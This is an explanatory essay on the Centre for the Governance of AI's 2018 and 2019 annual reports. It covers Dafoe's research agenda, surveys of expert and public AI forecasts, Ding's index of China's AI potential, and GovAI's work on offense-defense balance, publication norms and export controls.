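# The Centre for the Governance of AI's annual reports for 2018 and 2019

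## The centre, its research questions and its two reports

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI governance, meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. By its own account, it began at Yale University in 2016 with the political scientist Allan Dafoe as founding director, became an academic centre at the University of Oxford in 2018, and left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. At Oxford it was based at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024. By the end of 2018, the group had changed its name from "Governance of AI Program" to "Center for the Governance of AI". GovAI presented this change as a signal of growth in its first annual report, which covered 2018. It also published a second annual report, for 2019.

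### Two web pages

Both reports are short web pages, roughly 2,000 words for 2018 and 2,600 for 2019. Markus Anderljung, who ran GovAI's operations and policy engagement, announced the first on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December 2018. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them give high priority to extreme risks from AI. Anderljung announced the second report there on 14 January 2020, describing it as "recently published".

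The index on GovAI's current website gives different dates, 31 December 2018 and 31 December 2019. The first cannot be right, since Anderljung had linked to the finished report ten days earlier. The index blurbs for both years also repeat the opening of the 2020 report with the year changed, so somebody probably filled in the entries later. The exact date of the 2019 report is uncertain, but it is no later than 14 January.

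Neither announcement received any comments on the Forum. The EA Newsletter (2019) of 8 January, which went to 50,914 subscribers, listed Dafoe's research agenda among the new releases in its entry for FHI but did not mention the annual report.

Each report opens with a letter from Dafoe, followed by sections on research, public engagement, and team and growth. The research sections consist mostly of titles, authors and a few lines of abstract. The letters begin almost identically, with Dafoe's view that the governance of AI is the most important global issue of the coming decades. He added in 2018 that it "remains highly neglected", but left this clause out in 2019.

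Neither report contains a ranked list of priorities or a project-by-project plan. In the first letter, Dafoe promised brief notes on plans for 2019. Nearly all of them concern hiring and scholarships, and the only research topic is further work on China. In the 2019 letter, he listed seven topics that the year's work had covered, ending with "And others…".

### The 2018 research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a separate 53-page research agenda, sets out the priorities and open questions behind the work in both reports. Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and version 1.0 on 27 August 2018.

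Dafoe starts from a hypothetical case in which a leading AI lab concludes that, with a big push, it could in 6 to 24 months develop techniques that outperform humans in strategic fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or perhaps AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to build them safely, or which rules for their use would turn out well. Dafoe sees the governance problem as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. He distinguishes it from AI safety, the technical study of how to build such systems so that they behave as intended. Governance concerns the institutions around the builders and users: their incentives, time and training, and the organisations they work in.

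The agenda is about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Dafoe used a somewhat lower threshold of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, partly because most people who saw the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary.

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is "robust totalitarianism". Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. The second is war between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, shift power quickly enough to tempt a state into a preventive war, or speed up a crisis beyond human control. The third is broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. Dafoe thinks this is much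 more dangerous if labs or countries are racing, since safety work takes time and money. The fourth is more gradual. Even if the world avoided the other three, competition might erode its values, because each actor would keep facing a steep trade-off between what it ultimately wants and what keeps it competitive.

Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He therefore concludes that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. The claim that they are sufficient is weaker, because it assumes that somebody can build safe AI at a bearable cost, and Dafoe leaves that question open. He lists views ranging from "easy", where safety adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, through a middle range of 10–100%, to "hard or near impossible", where safety costs more than the system itself, and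 he also includes "we don't know".

The agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparing the task to building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, AI politics is like the quarrels among developers and residents, and AI ideal governance is like the master plan.

Questions about the technical landscape include whether powerful capabilities will arrive one by one or nearly all at once, and how progress depends on computing power, talent, data and money. Dafoe wanted explicit models that would make many testable predictions, rather than experts' occasional guesses. This cluster also includes forecasting and the question of how much must be given up for safety.

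AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Its questions include whether surveillance and persuasion technology will make authoritarian states more durable, what might suddenly shift public opinion as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957, when a government would take control of AI research or close it off, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. Dafoe conjectures that six conditions make international agreement more likely, and he finds AI unpromising on four of them: agreement on what compliance means, easy verification, low risk to a party if others cheat, and weak incentives to cheat. He was more hopeful about the other two. The parties might come to perceive a shared interest in avoiding disaster, and he saw fairly cooperative relations between China and the West in 2018.

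Ideal governance concerns what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe asks which values different groups could agree on, and how an institution strong enough to provide security could resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. He also suggests that it may be easier to agree now to share future wealth, while nobody knows who will own it. He calls this the least developed cluster, both in the document and in the field. It takes up four pages, compared with 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for politics.

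Dafoe warned readers in the preface not to expect "strong advice about what work to prioritize". He said this was deliberate, because the research community had a vast range of work to do and individuals should specialise by comparative advantage, interest and insight. He was willing to advise particular people. He recommended that everyone else look for questions that are important, tractable and neglected or, more simply, begin with whatever interests them most.

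Dafoe doesn't rank the topics, but he suggests that some matter more than others. He introduces international security with the words "potentially most importantly". He considers domestic politics generally less relevant if very capable AI arrives within ten years, and thinks economic rivalry matters most as long as AI brings no strategic military benefit. A reader with a firm view on timing could derive a partial ranking from these remarks.

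At the end of 2018, a reviewer comparing AI safety organisations for prospective donors thought the agenda introduced the field well to future researchers. The reviewer considered it potentially very valuable to people highly concerned about governance, because new fields benefit from lower barriers to entry, and saw its coverage of both general AI and narrower near-term systems as a major plus. This praise carries some weight because the reviewer generally placed a lower value on strategy papers and doubted that politicians could do much for AI safety. However, it applies to the agenda as an introduction, not as a guide for a research group's work.

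GovAI's 2018 report described the research agenda as the most comprehensive attempt to date to orient researchers to the field's problems, although Dafoe had written in the agenda's preface that it was not "close to comprehensive or detailed". Both descriptions can be true because there were so few comparable agendas.

### Where the effort went

GovAI described ten works in the 2018 report, though Dafoe wrote of "over 10 research outputs" in his letter. For 2019 GovAI counted one major report, nine academic publications and a doctoral thesis, eleven in all. Sorting these 21 entries into Dafoe's clusters takes some judgement, but the agenda helps because he cites six of the other nine works from 2018 at particular points in it.

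| Where the work belongs | 2018 report | 2019 report | Different works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI politics | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| AI ideal governance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The field as a whole | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Existential risk in general | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The technical landscape cluster contains a survey of machine learning researchers about future progress, Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, and a 2019 paper on what would follow if AI systems needed less data. Ding's report could also go under politics, since much of it concerns Chinese policy, but Dafoe cites it where he discusses measuring each country's inputs to AI. Moving it would leave the technical cluster with only two works from the two years.

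Politics is the largest group, however the publications are classified. In 2018 it consisted of a multi-author report on malicious uses of AI, a reading list on international security, and "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe. The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, given what each side spends. The 2019 entries are the journal version of that paper, a survey of American opinion in two forms, a chapter by Ding on the interests behind China's strategy, a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders, and Jade Leung's thesis on who controls emerging technologies.

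Ideal governance received more attention than Dafoe's remark about its neglect would suggest. Work on it includes a chapter on policy for superintelligent AI and an essay arguing for conditional optimism. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits, followed in 2019, as did a paper on whether the world needs a central body for AI. That paper could also be classed under politics, where Dafoe discusses international agencies.

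The rest do not fit any cluster. The agenda and a paper on near-term and long-term framings of AI risk concern the whole field. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and an article on "boring apocalypses" deal with existential risks from many causes besides AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

Several of the agenda's questions received little or no attention. No entry in either list is mainly about totalitarianism, the first of Dafoe's four risks, or about the erosion of values through competition. No entry models an AI race, and none is devoted to verifying an agreement. The relation between inputs and progress, which Dafoe wanted researchers to model, appears only as a side topic. Jobs and inequality come up in the opinion survey and the Windfall Clause, but no entry measures or projects either.

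These gaps are in published research, and the lists do not cover everything GovAI did. In 2019 GovAI added eight entries under op-eds and other public work, two technical reports on its own website, and six publications by research affiliates, who were based mainly elsewhere. The technical reports dealt with international standards and with agreements that could survive a turbulent transition to advanced AI, so counting them would add one work each to politics and ideal governance. Garfinkel had also written internal documents on the arguments for AI risk, which outsiders cannot classify. Many of these documents went to the Open Philanthropy Project, GovAI's main funder.

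### Works that appear in more than one year

The last column of the table is smaller than the sum of the other two because two works appear in both reports. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and Garfinkel and Dafoe's "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" were manuscripts in 2018 and journal articles in 2019. In the 2019 entries, GovAI mentioned the earlier version only for Bostrom's paper. The American opinion survey accounts for two of the eleven entries in 2019 alone, as a full report and as a conference paper.

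The overlap grew the following year. Six of the 2019 entries were papers for a conference on AI, ethics and society held in February 2020, and GovAI listed five of them again as its own publications in the 2020 report. By then, the paper on near-term and long-term risk had a new title. The chapter on superintelligence was also renamed, from "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" in the 2018 report to "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" in 2020, but remained in the same Oxford University Press volume. The expert survey in the 2018 list, by contrast, had already been in circulation since May 2017.

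GovAI also changed which publications it counted. The 2018 report has no separate heading for affiliates, and its main list includes the article on boring apocalypses, which Matthijs Maas wrote with two University of Copenhagen researchers. The 2019 report lists Maas's article on military arms control under affiliates' publications, so it is not among the eleven counted.

The main lists contain 10 works in 2018, 11 in 2019 and 17 in 2020, a rise of 70% over two years, but counting each work only in the year it first appears gives totals of 10, 9 and 11.

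## Studies of expert forecasts, American opinion and China

Most of the works in GovAI's two lists are arguments, proposals or conceptual papers. Three rest mainly on new measurements: a survey of machine learning researchers, a survey of the American public, and Jeffrey Ding's attempt to quantify China's AI potential. The subjects of all three have changed a great deal since, and some of the researchers' forecasts were for dates that have already passed.

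### The 2016 survey of researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers when AI would match people at particular tasks, at particular jobs and at everything. The lead author, Katja Grace, works at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI might develop. Her co-authors included Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at Yale. They sought out everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016. GovAI noted in its 2018 report that the paper was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research.

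The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." This definition is more demanding than the one in an earlier survey, which asked about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

Some respondents named the years by which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance of it arriving within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, showing the probability of HLMI arriving within any given number of years, and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061, which is the headline date.

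The headline date therefore differs from the median researcher's date, which was 2057. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

The wording of the questions mattered more than the statistics. According to the paper's regression, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI in about 29% less time than those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Both formats produce points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent forecaster's answers would agree. Since nobody knew which format was more accurate, Grace and colleagues averaged the results from the two.

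The other wording effect was much larger. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate date was 122 years away, 77 years later than the date for HLMI. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. These respondents put the automation of even the AI researcher's job 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied.

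Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74.

The sample looks reasonable. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, so people with strong views on the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random group of non-respondents and called the differences small, but respondents averaged only 2,741 citations, against 4,528 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1. These differences probably had little effect on the headline date, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast.

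Respondents were generally hopeful about the long-run effects of HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Nearly half wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

### Later rounds, and what AI had done by 2026

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round and compares them with those of earlier rounds.

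| Round | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The main date hardly changed over six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey from late 2019, on which Zhang, Dafoe and Markus Anderljung worked, also gave 2060. Among researchers in that survey who had already answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

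The forecast date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this does not appear to have affected opinion much. Question format cannot explain the shift either. Respondents given the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, still sooner than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour shrank from 104 years to 69, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what accounted for the gap.

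Critics have mostly questioned the sample, especially over the finding on extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, which is normal for a survey of this size, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar outcome, 5%, as everyone else. So the figure doesn't come from worried researchers being more likely to reply. A 5% guess from people who have barely considered the matter may not be good evidence of the actual risk, and Grace herself treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

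By late 2026 many of the forecasts for single tasks could be checked, and those for mathematics were the furthest off. In 2016 respondents thought it would take 43 years for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. Respondents in the next round, in December 2024, expected this in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after that round, and it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. These results don't strictly show that AI has reached the 2016 milestone, which also required it to come up with the theorems itself, but AI was able to do the proving decades earlier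 than respondents expected.

Respondents were too optimistic about at least one physical task. In 2016 they gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future. The 2016 forecasts were more accurate on language, with dates of 2024 for amateur-level translation and 2026 for a good high-school history essay. Language models could do both somewhat earlier.

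This pattern makes the HLMI date hard to judge even now, because "every task" includes the physical ones. Other forecasters have used narrower definitions and still disagree widely:

- The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. It asked in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050, on the assumption that it happens before 2100 at all, to which they gave 80%.
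- Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power have their central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI in 2027 that would let a company replace all its human AI researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. This is only one occupation, although it is the one that the 2016 respondents thought would take longest of the four they considered.

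Recent track records support the earlier dates, at least for software. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that a different group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, was about right on 2025's benchmarks for AI research. These results suggest giving little weight to 2061, or even 2047, as a date to plan around, though they don't prove that the same people are right about 2030 or 2040.

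### The survey of Americans

The polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's survey in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe had little earlier work to build on, so they aimed for breadth over depth, as GovAI put it in the 2019 report, and covered jobs, international cooperation, trust, regulation and forecasts in one questionnaire.

Of the respondents, 41% somewhat or strongly supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support was higher among college graduates (57%) than among people who had not gone beyond high school (29%).

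A much larger share, 82%, agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. This is one of the survey's least informative results, because the statement doesn't mention any drawbacks or say who would do the managing, and few people would say that a powerful technology should be managed carelessly. Zhang similarly noted in a later report for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, that the public almost unanimously supported careful management but was divided over how to regulate specific uses, namely police facial recognition, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons.

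Respondents most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, but only about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in either (50% and 49%). They trusted Facebook least. The survey took place about three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, so that result may have been partly specific to 2018.

Zhang and Dafoe also listed 13 governance challenges and had each respondent rate a random five. The challenges they rated most likely to affect them, and most important for governments and companies to deal with, were data privacy, AI-assisted surveillance, cyberattacks and the spread of fake or harmful content. These are closer to everyday experience than the great-power war and misaligned superhuman systems in Dafoe's 2018 research agenda. However, more respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence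 would be bad for humanity (34%, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction") than thought it would be good (26%).

They also expected it soon. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the expert survey, but the date is still much earlier than the experts' 2061. In 2018 it was natural to attribute the gap to how little most people knew about AI. The public's date now looks less naive, though hardly because people had foreseen language models.

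Americans have since become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In September 2026 Politico published a poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% thought AI could wipe out humanity, according to Express News (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. The 63% is not directly comparable with the 12% from 2018, because Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected to happen, and someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may well expect a good outcome.

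The public also now expects advances in AI later than experts do, whereas it used to expect them sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts. In the same survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

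Survey answers depend heavily on whether the question is about AI in general or about the respondent's own life. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published it. 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. A single question about "AI", like the one that produced the 41% figure in 2018, cannot separate these two beliefs.

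GovAI itself came back to the subject in January 2025 with a review of the polling, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*

### Ding's index of AI potential

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* came out in March 2018, eight months after the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ding, then a researcher at GovAI, compared the plan with China's earlier science and technology programmes and assessed the country's resources for developing AI. In the report's best-known result, China scored 17 on his AI Potential Index and the United States scored 33.

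Ding built the index from four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research (including talent) and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he took one to three existing statistics and calculated each country's percentage of the world total. He averaged the percentages within each driver, then averaged the four results, giving each driver equal weight.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
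|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of programmable chips | 6 | 46 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 6 |
| Research and talent | AI experts; papers at a major AI conference | 17 | 37 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding | 26 | 41 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only on data. This finding contradicted many commentators at the time, who said China had already caught up with the United States or was about to overtake it.

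The ratio of roughly one to two depends heavily on weighting the inputs equally. Without hardware, the scores would be 21 and 28, and China would look fairly close. Without data, they would be 16 and 41. Nobody could establish in 2018 how much a country's chips should count compared with its mobile phone users. The index therefore supports the claim that China was behind on most inputs, but not a precise estimate of how far behind.

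Some of the individual measures are also weak. The number of phone users is weak evidence of whether a company has the right data for a given system. A country's share of chip production is a poor measure of the chips its companies can use, because they can buy from abroad if other governments allow it. US export controls later restricted such purchases. The measures of investment and start-up funding also count some of the same money.

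The index does not measure how good a country's AI systems are, since it includes only inputs and signs of activity. GovAI blurred the distinction between potential and capabilities in its 2018 report by writing that Ding had used an index of "AI potential" to benchmark China's "current AI capabilities".

By 2026 there were better measurements of China's AI inputs. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it points to hardware, the driver on which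 Ding had found China weakest.

The models themselves are much closer. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December. Chinese developers got this close with far less domestic hardware than their American rivals, which is a reason to doubt that any weighted average of national inputs would have predicted it.

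## Analyses of security and proposals for policy

GovAI's researchers also tried to work out in advance whether AI would help attackers or defenders, whether labs should publish work that criminals could use, whether the United States could keep AI from its rivals, and who should get the profits. They used simple models, comparisons with other technologies and legal argument. By late 2026 there was some evidence on all four questions, though little on some of them.

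*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a multi-author report from 2018, surveyed security threats from the misuse of AI and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate them. According to GovAI, more than 50 news outlets covered it. The report stressed that digital attacks are unusually easy to scale up, which raises the question of what happens when defenders scale up too.

### When attack and defense both grow

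In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that when attackers and defenders both double their efforts, the effects often don't cancel out. Growth on both sides tends to favor the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, on average n·p·(1−p). For a program with 20 flaws, the numbers are:

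| Chance of finding each flaw (both sides) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8 |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws that the defender has overlooked. Past the halfway point, the defender finds so many flaws that few are left for the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the number of flaws the attacker can use is min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N. N is the total number of flaws, A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, and one unit of effort yields one expected discovery. When the efforts are equal and p = A/N, the formula reduces to the expression in the example.

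Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. The attacker can mass its troops at a few points, while a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to spread out. If a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through, then 0.8 units get through when each side has one unit. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, and with five each, none do.

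Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully covered point must be nearly safe, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, the attacker must have gaps to exploit before then, and the attack as a whole must fail unless it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could form a wall around a ship. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, an average of 2 missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms.

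The security researcher Eric Rescorla held the main rival view on software. He had argued in 2005 that defenders achieve little by searching for flaws, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a similar result at low levels of effort. In the top row of the table, the defender's work removes only 0.2 of the attacker's two flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this would stop being true as both sides got better at searching.

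For AI, the model suggests a dangerous period followed by a safer one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) warned that automated tools for finding flaws could help attackers most at first, even if the tools eventually let developers find and patch every flaw in a program. They had also noted that defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which might offset the attackers' advantage.

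In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to this kind of patching. After a defender finds a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, and the fix may break something else. The simple model omits these steps and assumes that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. The rush to patch shows that discovery has sped up a great deal, but it doesn't show whether defenders have passed the halfway point. That depends on the share of all flaws they find, which nobody knows, and on how quickly developers add new ones, which the model also omits.

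The model also treats everyone who wants to patch a system as a single defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) builds on it to study organizations that lag behind the best cyberdefense. Large technology companies invest heavily in security, and their customers get some of the benefit, but many customers run homegrown software they must protect themselves. If the attacker in the 20-flaw example finds 90% of the flaws in such software and its owner finds 30%, the attacker has 12.6 usable flaws instead of 1.8. AI could therefore make the largest companies safer while making a small hospital less safe.

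*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the more basic objection that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it toward defense either way. This counts more against overall verdicts than against Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose main point is about timing. If new tools are likely to help attackers first, there is a good case for giving defenders early access.

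### Whether to publish AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, out of concern that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, said that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same.

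Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments also apply to AI research. They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, and whether attackers could use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe considered the same two questions and three more: how many people will work on a defense, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

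Software flaws do well on these tests because attackers can often find them without help, developers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI were more like the locks. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Automatic detection of AI-generated content may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The large technology companies that have to defend their platforms employ many AI researchers, so they may learn less from a publication than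 attackers do.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wrote that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to set a norm, but it gives a single lab little reason to hold back if its competitors won't.

They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction" of cases. They weighed only effects on security, so their conclusion is not a general case against openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied their framework to the release of capable AI models and tentatively reached a similar conclusion.

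In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom suggests that there may be some level of technology at which civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which nobody can reliably stop every dangerous individual or state.

Recent decisions by AI companies involve far more capable systems than GPT-2. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement over it. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and anyone can now train it further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

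Hacking is an awkward case for Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Software is easier to fix than social habits, which favors openness. But a model that can hack can help people find and exploit many flaws that they couldn't have found themselves, and no single patch would fix them all.

Alibaba was more restrictive, launching Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Its reasons may have been commercial. Neither decision tests the framework directly, because that would require data on how much misuse each release caused or prevented.

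### Export controls

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risks. According to GovAI's summary, AI could change political and economic conditions in ways that push even competent, well-meaning leaders into risky choices. Rivalry between the United States and China is one example.

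When the US government was considering export controls on AI, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) warned in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that the controls could intensify the rivalry and would probably not work well. Export controls work only if a country controls enough of a technology's supply to make a difference and the technology is hard to smuggle. The United States had a monopoly on few components of AI, and anyone can send software over the internet or carry it on a thumb drive. Restrictions on people could backfire, because more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, and the largest group came from China.

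Leung and colleagues also thought that controls could damage American companies. Their main example was communications satellites. The US share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, and they attributed part of the fall to a 1999 law. Most of that fall must have happened before the law could have had much effect, which weakens the example.

Leung and colleagues made one important exception, for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI chips. A few democratic countries still led in these, so controls on them could plausibly work. In 2022 the US government introduced controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment, close to the case the paper had singled out.

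Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) identified cloud computing as a loophole but warned that closing it could harm research at American universities. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

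Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, but it suggests that the earlier controls left a large gap and that computing power is a real constraint.

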